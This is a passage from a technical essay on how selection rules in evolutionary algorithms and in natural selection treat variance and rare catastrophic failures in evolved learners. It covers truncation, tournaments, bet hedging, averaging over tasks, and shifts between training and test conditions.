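Each rule mostly produced the winner the theory predicts. Truncation at the top 10% consistently converged on 22, and truncation at the top half converged on 10. Proportional selection heavily favored 16 but didn't eliminate the others. Its preference for 16 over 22 is weak because their means differ by only about 2%, and noise in a population of 100 can often hide that difference.

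Truncation at the top half chose the most cautious player here because failure in Die4 is common. Players with thresholds 16 and 22 lose everything in more than half of their games, so their median result is a failure, which would not be true of a player that fails on one task in a hundred.

The result was more extreme in the experiments with thresholds from 1 to 64, where the best threshold for the 90% quantile is 42. A player with this threshold loses everything in about 90% of games, and its mean score is only about 4.5, compared with about 7 for the best thresholds. But it scores at least 42 just often enough for such players to fill the top tenth of the population.

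Finite populations did not always settle on these winners quickly. Under truncation at the top half, a population of 200 usually reached the predicted threshold within 1,000 generations. At the top 10%, doing so took more than 1,000 individuals, and populations below 400 gave very noisy results. Under proportional selection, small populations contained a wide mixture of thresholds around the predicted one. The theorems therefore describe the direction of selection, but a real run with a few dozen individuals may end up elsewhere.

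### Tournaments can go round in circles

In a tournament between two individuals, the mean and the quantiles matter only indirectly. What counts is h_ij, the chance that genotype i beats genotype j in a single comparison, with ties broken at random. In an infinite population,

w_i(t + 1) = 2 w_i(t) × Σ_j h_ij w_j(t)

A genotype that beats every other one more than half the time should take over, but there may be no such genotype. In Die4, threshold 16 beats 10 in 53.5% of comparisons, 22 beats 16 in 50.4%, and 10 beats 22 in 54.8%. The higher threshold wins whenever it scores, but 22 fails so much more often than 10 that it loses most of their comparisons.

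In the infinite-population model, the share of the population at each of the three thresholds therefore rises and falls in turn. The population would be in balance with roughly 55% at threshold 16, 40% at 22 and 5% at 10, but it doesn't settle there. These proportions may explain why the finite populations under tournament selection also tended towards 16, with much larger fluctuations than under proportional selection.

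Economists had found the same kind of cycle earlier. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether a taste for risk evolves when the individual with the highest outcome in a small group produces all the group's offspring. Such contests resemble patent races and competition for mates, and they have the same mathematics as tournament selection.

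Their examples include three options with the same mean, 1:

- A safe option always yields 1.
- An option with occasional disasters yields 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise.
- An option with occasional triumphs yields 2.5 one-third of the time and 0.25 otherwise.

In a contest between two, the option with disasters beats the safe one two-thirds of the time, and the safe option beats the one with triumphs equally often. The option with triumphs beats the one with disasters in five comparisons out of nine, which completes the cycle. Pairwise contests therefore favour options that are usually a little better, even if they carry an occasional large loss or miss an occasional large gain. They do not favour risk in general. A fast learner that seldom fails resembles the option with occasional disasters.

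Larger contests increasingly favour options that can produce the very best outcomes. Dekel and Scotchmer showed that, in sufficiently large groups, the option with the better chances of the highest outcomes wins, regardless of its chances of lower ones. In the extreme case, one contest covers the entire population and a single winner produces the next generation. They compared an option that yields 1 or 2 with equal probability and one that yields 0 or 2. The first is better, but in a large population somebody almost always gets a 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 hardly ever matters. The population alternates between the two options and spends about half its time in each. An algorithm that keeps only the best candidate from a large generation would have the same weakness.

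### Why rare disasters cost so little

The update equation for truncation puts a limit on what a rare disaster can cost. Suppose a genotype fails with probability p, and a failure always leaves its score below the cut-off. If H(x_c) is its chance of passing when it doesn't fail, its overall chance of passing is

G_i(x_c) = (1 − p) × H(x_c)

Failures therefore remove a fraction p of the genotype's chances to reproduce. The formula does not include the size of the failure, so error rates of 60% and 100% and the destruction of a spacecraft all have the same effect, as long as each puts the individual below the cut-off.

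Suppose a population starts with equal shares of steady learners and risky learners that fail 3% of the time, and the top half reproduces after each learner does one task. The risky learners that don't fail make up 48.5% of the population, and all of them rank above the steady learners. Steady learners fill the other 1.5% needed to complete the top half, so risky learners make up 97% of the next generation. One generation later, the steady learners are gone. Under proportional selection, the risky learners' share would instead fall from 50% to about 49.93% in the first generation.

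The same calculation gives the failure rate above which truncation favours the steady learners. While the risky learners are few, their share is multiplied each generation by (1 − p)/θ, which is above 1 whenever p is below 1 − θ. They take over at any failure rate below 50% if the top half reproduces, and below 90% if the top tenth does. To favour the steady learners at p = 3%, the algorithm would have to keep more than 97% of the population. Evolution would then be very slow, with the share of risky learners falling by only about 1% per generation at θ = 98%.

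Proportional selection also limits how much a failure can reduce a genotype's expected offspring, because it cannot use scores below zero. A genotype whose failures score zero also loses a share p of its expected offspring. The rules differ more in how much they reward small advantages. The risky learner's usual lead of 1.5 percentage points has only a small effect under proportional selection, but under truncation it can determine whether the learner reproduces or dies.

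### Averaging over several tasks

One remedy is to test each individual on several tasks and select on the average score. Goschin and colleagues note that averaging narrows the distribution of scores but never reduces it to a single point, so the choice of selection rule still matters. The two learners from the example show how many tasks averaging can require.

With n tasks, the risky learner saves 1.5 points on each task and loses an extra 59.5 points for each failure. It beats the steady learner's average if it has fewer than one failure for every 39.7 tasks. At a failure rate of 3%, the results are as follows:

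| Tasks averaged | Failures with which the risky learner still wins | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 30 | 0 | 40% |
| 39 | 0 | 30% |
| 40 | 0 or 1 | 66% |
| 100 | up to 2 | 42% |
| 1,000 | up to 25 | about 20% |

The steady learner has the better mean throughout, but the risky learner wins most comparisons when each score averages 22 tasks or fewer. Adding tasks generally favors the steady learner, though not at every step. With 39 tasks, the risky learner loses if it fails once, but with 40 it can fail once and still win, so its chance of winning jumps from 30% to 66%. A designer who slightly increases the number of tasks could therefore select reliable learners less often.

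These figures apply when each task brings an independent chance of failure. If a genotype's failures depend on the starting weights, the algorithm must also draw new weights for every trial. Testing one trained network on more samples from the same task would not add independent trials.

Some researchers recommend taking the median of repeated trials instead of the mean. *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (2019) gives two examples where the median is better, provided that the median of the noisy score rises with the true fitness. Using the median makes sense when extreme scores are measurement errors, but it discards the information that matters when they are real failures of the learner. With 11 trials and a failure rate of 3%, the median reflects a failure only if at least six trials fail, which happens about three times in ten million.

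### The bonus for spread

When scores are roughly normal, a simple formula describes how truncation trades the mean against the spread. Let a genotype have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Averaging n independent trials leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n. If z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share θ of a normal distribution remains, the quantile that truncation rewards is

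μ + z × σ/√n

The second term is the bonus for spread. With a cutoff at the top 10%, z is 1.28. Suppose two genotypes have standard deviations of 5 points and 1 point. With a single trial, the more variable one can have a mean up to 5.1 points lower and still win. This gap falls to 1.3 points with 16 trials and 0.5 with 100. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it requires four times as many.

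Quantitative geneticists reached a matching result for animal and plant breeding, where breeders also keep the top share of a population. Hill and Zhang (2004), in *Effects on phenotypic variability of directional selection arising through genetic differences*, considered a gene that changes the mean of a trait by a and its variance by b. Under truncation, its selective advantage is

i × a/σ + ½ × i × x × b/σ²

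Here x is the cut-off in standard deviations, the same quantity as z, and i measures the intensity of selection. A small increase in the standard deviation, Δσ, raises the variance by about 2σ × Δσ. Substituting this for b gives an advantage of (i/σ) × (a + x × Δσ), so an increase in the standard deviation adds x times as much advantage as an equal increase in the mean. For single trials, the quantile formula gives the same ratio.

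Hill and Zhang also found that the effect on variance is likely to be greatest when selection is intense and acts on individual performance rather than family averages. Averaging over a family has a similar effect to averaging over trials. In a later review, *Genetic analysis of environmental variation*, Hill and Mulder (2011) put the boundary at selecting half of the animals. If breeders select fewer, and genes influence the variability of the trait, that variability should increase.

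At exactly 50%, z is zero and the bonus disappears, so truncation at the top half selects on the mean if scores are normal. This does not hold for a learner with rare disasters, because its median is better than its mean. With a single task, the formula would predict a win for the steady learner in the example, but the risky one wins 97% of comparisons.

With enough tasks the averages become roughly normal, but the formula shows that the problem persists under intense selection. At p = 3%, the risky learner's standard deviation is about 10.1 points, and its mean is 0.285 points worse than the steady learner's. When selection keeps the top 10%, the advantage from its larger spread outweighs this deficit until each score is an average over about 2,000 tasks.

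### What Bullinaria's schemes selected

These results suggest an explanation for the rare failures in Bullinaria's networks. His schemes ranked individuals by their performance on one random task each and kept the fitter half, or removed the losers of pairwise contests. None selected directly on a mean over tasks. A network's score for one year averaged 1,200 samples, but they all came from the same task and the same starting weights, so they count as only one trial for exposing failures to learn. The extra years in the G1+G1 score do not change this.

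Applying the theory here is an inference, since his populations were finite and went through recombination and mutation. Tied scores are a more serious complication, because the truncation theorem assumes continuous scores and a different quantile for each genotype, but many of his trained networks made no errors.

Once more than half of a G1 population has a perfect final year, the truncation cut-off falls among these tied networks, so only perfect networks can be in the fitter half. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, a genotype's success is proportional to its chance of a perfect year, not to its median or mean. A network with one wrong answer out of 1,200 then does no better than one that never learned its task. This fits the fast learners' takeover under G1, since slow learners more often had a few errors left.

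The steady-state scheme is closer to a tournament of two, although the contest decides which individual dies instead of which one reproduces, and the contestants differ in age. A network that never learns will probably lose its first contest against a trained adult, but the loss removes only that network. A genotype that fails on 1% of tasks therefore loses at most about 1% of its individuals in this way. Even removing the worst 10% each year, instead of the losers of random pairs, would probably not have eliminated such a genotype, because its failures would be too rare to affect the quantile at the cut-off.

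Averaging each score over many tasks would probably have changed the results most under G1, where it would have rewarded the slow learners for their lower mean error at the end of training. In the steady-state scheme, averaging might have made little difference, because the fast populations had the better mean across all ages despite their failures.

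## When natural selection penalises variance

Truncation selection favours variance when only a small top share of the population reproduces, but natural selection often penalises it. Population biologists have calculated the size of this penalty, which is tiny when each individual's luck is independent but can be large when all the members of a lineage (a genotype and its descendants) have good or bad luck together.

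Variance in offspring number reduces a type's expected share of the next generation because individuals compete for a limited number of places. Suppose half of a population is a safe type that always produces one offspring per member. The other half is a risky type that produces 0.5 per member in a bad generation and 1.5 in a good one. The risky type makes up 0.5/1.5, or 33%, of the population after a bad generation and 1.5/2.5, or 60%, after a good one. The average is 47%, so the risky type tends to lose ground even though both types have the same mean number of offspring. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains this as diminishing returns. A type that reproduces more also raises the population average, so doubling its offspring less than doubles its relative success.

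Frank gives a condition that covers both independent and shared luck. If average reproductive success is close to 1, type 1 tends to increase when

μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂²

For each type, μ is the mean number of offspring, σ² is the variance of individual success, and q is the type's share of the population. The correlation ρ measures how strongly two carriers of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. The condition assumes that fluctuations are small and unrelated between the two types.

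### Independent luck within a generation

In a population of N individuals with independent luck, a type with share q has Nq carriers, and the variance of their average success is σ²/(Nq). This amounts to setting ρ to 1/(Nq) in Frank's condition. The share q cancels, which leaves each type with an effective fitness of

μ − σ²/N

The population geneticist John Gillespie published this approximation in the 1970s. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026) replace N with the effective population size and state that the approximation applies when no variation affects a whole generation at once.

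Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, simulated competition between safe individuals, who always received a payoff of 10, and risk-takers, who had an even chance of 5 or 15. Each individual made one choice in its life and then reproduced in proportion to its payoff. Each run started with equal numbers of both types and ended when one type had taken over completely. The safe type took over in 53 to 56% of runs, with no significant difference between populations of 10 and 1,000.

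The formula explains why population size made no difference. With payoffs divided by 10, the risk-takers' variance is 0.25, so the safe type has an advantage of 0.25/N per generation. A type that starts with half the population and has a small advantage s takes over with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−Ns)). Here Ns is 0.25 for any N, so the safe type's probability is about 56%. A larger population makes the advantage smaller but also gives selection more time to act before one type takes over by chance.

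Even this small effect nearly disappears when individuals make several choices. With ten choices per lifetime, the variance of the average payoff is a tenth as large, and the predicted chance of winning falls to 50.6%. Kolodny and Stern could not distinguish the result from 50% in 5,000 runs.

They also varied the chance of the high payoff from 10% to 80% while holding the mean and variance constant, and the safe type still won about 55% of the time. Under proportional selection, then, a rare large loss costs about as much as frequent small fluctuations with the same variance. (Under truncation, the same change in the payoffs decided which type won.)

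A slight change in the fitness function can outweigh the variance penalty. When reproduction was proportional to the payoff raised to the power 1.26, the risk-takers won 52.5% of runs in populations of 10, 95.5% in populations of 100, and all 10,000 runs in populations of 1,000. The exponent raises their mean fitness by about 4%, while the variance penalty is about 4% in a population of 10 and 0.4% in a population of 100.

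The approximation is less reliable when an outcome is so rare that it may not occur at all. In one simulation with 50 individuals, risk-takers received 500 about 1% of the time and 5 otherwise, while the safe type always received 10. With fitness equal to the payoff raised to the power 1.5, the risk-takers' expected fitness was nearly four times that of the safe type, yet they won only 27% of the runs. There is a 78% chance that none of the 25 initial risk-takers gets the high payoff in the first generation. A rare disaster can fail to occur in the same way, which would help a flawed type take over a small population.

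For a learner with rare failures, the within-generation penalty is usually negligible. The risky learner from the earlier example fails on 1% of tasks. If its fitness is the percentage of correct answers, its mean is 98.9 and its variance is 35. Dividing the variance by the mean puts it on the scale of the formula, so in a population of 200, the size Bullinaria used, the penalty is 35/(200 × 98.9), or about 0.002 percentage points. The risky learner's lead over the steady learner is 0.9 points, about 500 times the penalty.

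### Shared luck and the geometric mean

When a whole lineage has the same luck, there is nothing to average out within a generation. Its size after T generations is its initial size multiplied by T growth factors, one after another. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the logarithms, and over many generations their average approaches its expected value. The long-run growth factor is therefore

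G = exp(E[ln f])

where f is the growth factor in a single generation. This is the geometric mean fitness. With two equally likely factors, it is the square root of their product.

Suppose a lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 in good generations and 0.6 in bad ones, and both are equally likely. The lineage tends to shrink over time, even though the arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.05, because one good and one bad generation together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The geometric mean is therefore √0.9, or about 0.95 per generation.

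After 100 generations, the expected size of the lineage is about 130 times its initial size, but a lineage with 50 good and 50 bad generations has shrunk to 0.5% of its initial size. Only about 14% of lineages have grown, and a few very large ones account for the high expectation.

A useful approximation comes from expanding the logarithm around the mean μ:

ln f ≈ ln μ + (f − μ)/μ − (f − μ)²/(2μ²)

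On average the middle term is zero and the last is σ²/(2μ²). Taking the exponential gives

G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

In the example, σ² is 0.2025, so the approximation gives 0.954, while the exact value is 0.949. This penalty does not shrink as the population grows, unlike the penalty for independent luck.

The approximation breaks down for rare total failures. If a lineage has a growth factor of 1 in 99% of generations and 0 in the other 1%, the approximation gives 0.985. The true geometric mean is zero, because a single zero ends the lineage.

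Frank warns that the slogan "natural selection maximises geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps. When types compete for a fixed number of places, the penalty for variance depends on how common each type is. If luck is perfectly shared, ρ is 1 and the penalty in Frank's condition is qσ². This matches the geometric mean approximation when a type makes up half the population, but is close to zero when the type is rare. A rare risky type can therefore increase on average even if its geometric mean is lower than its competitor's. It may still die out, and in the long run the type with the higher geometric mean is more likely to take over.

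### Bet hedging

Bet hedging is a strategy that lowers arithmetic mean fitness but raises geometric mean fitness by reducing variation between generations. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) traces the idea to Kelly's 1956 work on gambling. A gambler with favourable odds maximises the average return by betting everything on each race, but one loss can then wipe out all the earlier winnings.

The lineage with growth factors of 1.5 and 0.6 could hedge if some of its members had a safe alternative with a factor of exactly 1. If a quarter of each generation takes the risk, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.125 in good generations and 0.9 in bad ones. Hedging lowers its arithmetic mean to 1.0125 but raises its geometric mean to about 1.006. The lineage therefore grows slowly, whereas it would shrink if every member took the risk and stay the same size if none did. Its long-run growth is highest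 when exactly a quarter of its members take the risk.

Biologists call this diversified bet hedging, because one genotype produces individuals that behave differently, so they do not all fail together. The classic example is a desert plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the same year. In conservative bet hedging, every individual follows a low-risk strategy. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) suggests that birds with apparently small clutches may be doing this. Larger clutches do better on average over the years, but smaller ones survive much better in bad years.

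Haaland and colleagues also point out that playing safe counts as bet hedging only if it lowers expected fitness. An animal that chooses the safe option because it has the higher mean fitness is not hedging.

### How much luck relatives have to share

Haaland and colleagues varied the correlation between individuals' luck to find out when hedging evolves. In their simulations, a safe option always yielded 1.8, while a variable option yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, for a mean of 2. A gene set the probability that its carrier would take the variable option. Populations of up to 5,000 asexual individuals evolved for 2,000 seasons, with 100 repeats for each setting.

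The correlation, g, ranged from 0 to 1. In each season the environment was good or bad overall, and each individual experienced those conditions with probability 0.5 + g/2. At g = 0 each individual's luck was independent, and at g = 1 everyone who chose the variable option received the same payoff. Each individual made one, two, five or ten choices before reproducing and accumulated the payoffs.

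When g was 0 or 0.25, the variable choice took over regardless of the number of decisions. The gene for taking the risk spread even with one decision and no correlation, where about half of the risk-takers hardly reproduced, because the other half did well enough to make up for them in every generation.

The safe choice won clearly only when correlations were high and decisions were few. With a single decision, a lineage of risk-takers grows by a factor of 2 + 1.8g in good seasons and 2 − 1.8g in bad ones, before competition limits the population. The geometric mean of these factors falls below the safe payoff of 1.8 once g exceeds about 0.48, and is 0.87 at g = 1.

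The disadvantage quickly disappears as the number of decisions increases. At g = 1, the geometric mean of the variable payoff per decision rises to 1.32 with two decisions, 1.78 with five and 1.91 with ten. In the simulations, risk-taking was about as successful as playing safe when there were five decisions, and nearly universal when there were ten.

In a second version of the model, individuals had different energy reserves, and fitness was an S-shaped function of those reserves. Safe choices then evolved only when individuals made one or perhaps two decisions and shared most of their luck, both in finding food and in their initial reserves. When either kind of luck was mostly independent between individuals, enough members of a risky lineage did well in a bad season for the lineage to survive.

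### Risk-seeking winners without a taste for variance

Wu and Pulcu (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*. Their agents chose between two gambles, each with a reward m between 10 and 100 and a probability p of receiving it. An agent gave each gamble a subjective value of m^ρ × w(p), where w can exaggerate or understate the probability. The exponent ρ represents the agent's attitude to risk. A value of 1 is risk-neutral, and values above 1 are risk-seeking because they give large rewards extra weight.

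Choices were noisy. The probability of taking the left-hand gamble was

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is its lead in subjective value and β sets how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. Each simulation covered 100 generations, with one pair of gambles per generation, and Wu and Pulcu repeated it in 10,000 environments.

In a population of 45,000 with 15 strategies, the unbiased risk-neutral strategy came to dominate when choices were fairly reliable, and the unbiased risk-seeking strategy won when choices were very noisy. Wu and Pulcu then drew 1,000 strategies at random for each environment, and most of the winners were risk-seeking.

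These results do not contradict the variance penalties, because the model sets an agent's fitness to the expected value of its choices, so luck in payoffs has no effect. A gamble that pays 100 one time in ten gives the same fitness as one that pays 20 half the time. The agents also have equal access to the gambles, and one agent's choice does not affect what another receives.

Wu and Pulcu attribute the winners' success to how precisely they tracked the difference in expected value between the options. Suppose two gambles each pay out half the time, one paying 60 and the other 50. Their expected values are 30 and 25, and a risk-neutral agent with β = 0.4 picks the better one 88% of the time. An exponent of ρ = 1.5 raises the difference in subjective value from 5 to about 56, so the agent almost never makes a mistake, just as if its choices were less noisy.

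Used alone, such an exponent can distort comparisons between gambles with different probabilities. The most successful strategy mostly avoided this distortion because its exponent, ρ = 1.88, was nearly matched by its probability function, which was close to p^1.86. Its subjective value was therefore close to (m × p)^1.87, a power of the expected value. Although its exponent was risk-seeking, the strategy ranked gambles almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would, but with much larger differences in value between them. Given a 70% chance of 40 and a 30% chance of 90, with expected values of 28 and 27, it would almost always choose the first. A risk-neutral agent with β = 0.8 would do so only 69% of the time.

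The evidence that more competition increases risk seeking is also weak. Across eight sets of simulations with different numbers of competing strategies, the correlation was 0.346 and not significant (p = 0.40). A larger set of random strategies is also more likely to contain a well-matched pair of exponents, so the range of available strategies may have mattered more than the number of competitors.

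### Risk attitudes that come from learning

A genotype can influence how an individual deals with risk without containing any preference about risk. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, evolved simple learners that estimated the value of two options from experience. After each choice, a learner updated its estimate V of the chosen option with the reward R it received:

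new V = V + α(R − V)

Each learner inherited two values of the learning rate α, one for results better than expected and one for results worse than expected. If an option with an estimated value of 10 yields nothing, a learner whose rate for worse results is 0.8 cuts the estimate to 2 and will probably avoid the option next time, whereas a learner with a rate of 0.2 cuts it only to 8.

This kind of learning can make even an unbiased learner risk averse. Homma and Takezawa cite a 2007 analysis by Denrell in which the learner sees results only for the options it chooses. After a run of bad luck, it stops choosing the risky option, so it never discovers that its estimate of that option was too low.

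The safer option had the higher average reward in 35 tasks, and the riskier option did in 35 others. Populations evolved separately for each task over 5,000 generations. By the end, almost all learners preferred the option with the higher average. Where the safer option was better, the negative learning rate rose to between 0.63 and 0.93. In most tasks where the riskier option was better, it fell below 0.25, so a few bad results no longer made the learner avoid that option.

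Homma and Takezawa also evolved populations of 1,000 learners that each faced four tasks in a lifetime. When at least one task favoured the riskier option, the positive learning rate evolved to be higher on average than the negative one. Learners with these rates could learn to be cautious in some tasks and take risks in others. Selection had adjusted the learning rule so that learners found higher average rewards, and their attitudes to risk were a by-product.

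Risk aversion within a lifetime can also affect how individuals learn from each other. *Nonhuman gamblers* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2014), a review, describes simulations by Arbilly and colleagues in which the best food was rare and usually found only after several failed attempts. Individuals learning alone tended to give up on it, while social learners could follow others that had already succeeded. Social learning helped here by correcting a mistake about the food's mean payoff.

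The model by Pérez Velilla and Smaldino, by contrast, includes a direct variance penalty. Its individuals learn by copying others and can evolve a preference for copying members of a particular group. If most copying already succeeds, being more selective raises the success rate and reduces variance, so small populations should evolve a stronger preference. But the effect is small. In their formula, variance increases the preference by a factor of at most 1 + 1/N, where N is the effective population size, so the increase is at most 5% when N is 20.

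### Individual and shared tasks in evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm can give each individual its own task or give the whole generation the same one. With individual tasks, as in Bullinaria's experiments, a genotype's luck averages out over its carriers. If a failure scores zero and happens on 1% of tasks, a genotype with three carriers loses all of them in the same generation only once in a million generations. If the three share a task, this happens once in a hundred generations, and adding more carriers does not help.

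Sharing tasks therefore turns variance within a generation into variance between generations. How much this hurts the risky learner depends on how a failure affects fitness. If fitness is the percentage of correct answers, a failure still scores 40, and with shared tasks the learner's geometric mean is about 98.6, which is 0.3 points below its arithmetic mean but still above the steady learner's 98. Sharing tasks lowers the failure rate at which the steady learner becomes better only from about 2.5% to 1.7%.

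If a failure scores zero, the risky learner's geometric mean is also zero, and the steady learner should win if its lineage survives long enough. Under proportional selection, starting from equal shares, the risky learner would need about 300 generations without a failure to reach 99% of the population. There is a 95% chance of at least one shared failure in that time, and the first would eliminate the risky lineage. Under truncation selection, the risky learner could take over in one or two generations, usually before a failure occurred.

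After such a takeover, shared failures no longer help the steady learner. In nature, a population whose members all failed to reproduce would go extinct. *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations* (Xue and Leibler, 2017) shows that the risk of dying out by chance can favour bet hedging even in a constant environment, because populations face a trade-off between growth and survival. Most evolutionary algorithms remove this risk by refilling the population to a fixed size. If every individual fails equally badly, the algorithm still chooses parents from among them. A lineage can still disappear, however, when its competitors do better.

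The benefit of shared tasks also depends on what causes the failures. If failures depend on the starting weights as well as the task, as they seemed to in Bullinaria's networks, relatives with different starting weights may mostly succeed on a task that one of them fails. Differences in energy reserves protected risky lineages in a similar way in the simulations by Haaland and colleagues. To make such failures coincide, the algorithm would have to give relatives the same starting weights as well as the same task, and even then genetic differences could prevent the relatives from failing together.

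Testing each individual on several tasks per generation weakens the protection further. If the whole generation faces the same ten tasks and fitness is the average score, one failure lowers a lineage's score a tenth as much as it would on a single task. Selection then depends more on arithmetic mean performance, which favours the risky learner at a failure rate of 1%.

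## When test tasks differ from training tasks

The risky learner's 1% failure rate depends on the tasks as well as on the learner. If the tasks change after evolution has finished, the same learner can fail far more often. There are three kinds of change, and a designer can predict the effects of some better than others:

- **Changed frequencies:** the learner meets the same tasks as in training, but some have become more common.
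- **New tasks:** the learner meets tasks that never occurred in training.
- **Longer or larger tasks:** the learner meets a familiar kind of task, but with more training steps or a bigger network.

A real deployment can combine all three.

### Changed frequencies

Suppose the tasks on which the risky learner fails rise from 1% of cases in training to 10% in testing. Its mean error rises from 1.095% to 0.5 + 59.5 × 0.1 = 6.45%, while the steady learner's stays at 2%. Selection on the mean chose the risky learner because it did better on the training tasks, but its mean error on the test tasks is more than three times that of the steady learner it replaced.

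| Share of tasks that defeat the risky learner | Risky learner's mean error | Its CVaR, worst 5% | Its median error | Steady learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.095% | 12.4% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2% | 1.69% | 24.3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 3.475% | 60% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 6.45% | 60% | 0.5% | 2% |

CVaR on the training tasks partly indicates how much such changes can raise mean error. The average over the worst 10% of training cases is (1 × 60 + 9 × 0.5)/10, which is also 6.45%. The two figures match because CVaR at 10% equals the highest mean error that new frequencies can produce if no case becomes more than ten times as common. CVaR at 5% gives the corresponding limit for a twentyfold increase.

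This arithmetic is enough if the designer knows which tasks the learner fails on and how common they will be. In Bullinaria's experiments the failures had no obvious pattern, so nobody could have predicted whether a new mix of circles would make them more common. If bad starting weights cause the failures, and do so equally often on every task, changing the mix does not affect the failure rate.

If training used the new frequencies, the risky learner would lose under selection on the mean, because 10% is well above the break-even rate of about 2.5%. But it would still win under truncation selection on single tasks, with the top half reproducing.

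### New tasks, and longer or larger ones

A new task never appeared in training, so reweighting the training results cannot account for it. Any prediction has to assume that the new task resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the learner's performance. The same is true when a designer moves an evolved agent harness to another language model.

With longer or larger tasks, the designer can at least measure performance at several lengths or sizes and look for a trend. But some faults are very hard to detect within the training range. Suppose a learner has a one in 200,000 chance of failing at each step. It will fail in 1% of runs that last 2,000 steps, but in 22% of runs that last 50,000.

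Errors that compound are worse. A small error that grows by 0.1% per step is about seven times as large after 2,000 steps, which may do no harm. After 50,000 steps it would be 5 × 10²¹ times as large, so the run would have failed long before then.

### How evolution fits learning to its training range

Evolution adapts an agent's learning mechanisms to the amount of change and noise in its training tasks. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms in embodied agents* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) showed this with a simulated agent that predicts the value of food from its ingredients. Some ingredients are nutritious and others poisonous, and their values change during the agent's life as it switches at random between two environments.

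The agent starts with the average of the two environments' values. After each piece of food it receives a noisy report of the true value and changes its weights. A genetic algorithm evolved the rule for these changes from a general formula with eight terms, and in the prediction task it always arrived at roughly

change in weights = η × X × (R − y)

Here X is the amounts of the ingredients, R is the reported value, y is the agent's prediction and η is the learning rate. The form of the rule hardly depended on the environments, but the learning rate rose with the distance between the two environments and fell as the reports became noisier. When the distance was fairly small and the noise high, the learning rate evolved to about zero, so the agents kept their starting values for life.

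A simplified case with a single ingredient shows why not learning can be best. Let the ingredient be worth 1 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and always be present in the same amount. An agent that stays at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. For an agent that learns, noise with standard deviation σ causes a squared error that settles at

ησ²/(2 − η)

With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, this error is about 0.053, five times that of the agent that never learns. A lower learning rate would reduce the effect of the noise, but the agent might then barely adjust before the environment switched again.

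Now suppose the ingredient turns poisonous, with a value of −1. The agent that doesn't learn still predicts 0.9, and will treat the ingredient as food for the rest of its life. Its error is 1.9 instead of 0.1, so its squared error is 361 times as large as in training. An agent with η = 0.1 would bring its average error back below 0.1 after 28 pieces of food. Giannakakis and colleagues did not run this test, but the result follows from their learning rule.

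This failure would not be rare, because every agent with a learning rate of zero would fail in the new environment. Selection had correctly favoured such agents in the old environments.

How often the environment changes also matters. In one series of simulations, the evolved learning rate rose quickly as the environment switched more often, reached a peak, and then slowly declined to zero. When switches are very frequent, the agent does best by staying in the middle. Such an agent would be badly prepared for an environment that changes once and then stays the same.

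Giannakakis and colleagues also evolved moving agents, in which a second network turned the predictions into motion. Many of these agents learned food values with the wrong sign, but their motor networks had evolved to invert it, so they foraged just as well. Pairing such a learning rule with a different motor network could produce an agent that seeks out poison.

### Varying the environment during evolution

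An obvious remedy is to expose candidates to a wider range of conditions. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) tested how often those conditions should change. They evolved networks to balance two poles on a moving cart. The slope of the ground, its friction, and the starting positions and speeds of the cart and poles varied from trial to trial. A trial lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if a pole tilted too far or the cart left the track. The networks did not learn during their lives, so the experiment concerns only the outer loop of evolution.

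Every individual in a generation faced the same set of trials. In one condition this set stayed fixed for the whole run, in another it changed every generation, and in a third it changed every 100 generations. Milano and colleagues then tested the evolved controllers on 1,000 random trials from the same ranges. These are the best average scores, on a scale that appears to run to 1,000:

| When the trials changed | Best number of trials per individual | Score |
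|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 658.7 |
| Every generation | 25 | 709.5 |
| Every 100 generations | 25 | 760.2 |

If the set of trials is fixed, a condition missing from it never affects selection. If a condition makes up 1% of cases, a random set of 200 trials has a 13% chance of not containing it. Renewing a set of 25 trials every 100 generations exposes the lineage to about 5,000 different trials over 20,000 generations, which is roughly what the computing budget allowed.

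Changing the trials every generation provides far more variety but gave lower scores. Milano and colleagues argue that useful genetic changes need time to become established before conditions change again. Controllers did change most, in both genes and behaviour, when conditions changed every 100 generations, and the amount of change correlated with performance (about 0.5). This correlation does not show that faster change in the controllers caused the better scores. Intervals from 10 to 200 generations gave similar results.

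The test trials came from the same ranges as the training trials, so the experiment does not show how the controllers would perform on a steeper slope. The score is also an average. If it counts steps, a score of 760 could mean that a controller always drops a pole after 760 steps, or that it balances perfectly in three-quarters of trials and fails almost immediately in the others.

### When variation hides the differences between candidates

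Too much variation between trials makes fitness less informative, because scores then depend more on which trials each genotype happens to get than on differences between the genotypes. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) measured this effect in five simulated robots that had to jump, run or walk.

They evaluated each population twice and compared the two rankings. Without noise, every individual would keep its rank. If the scores were pure noise, individuals would move by about a third of the length of the ranking on average, because that is the average distance between two random points on a line. Carvalho and Nolfi defined the signal-to-noise ratio as

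(0.333 − average shift in rank)/0.333

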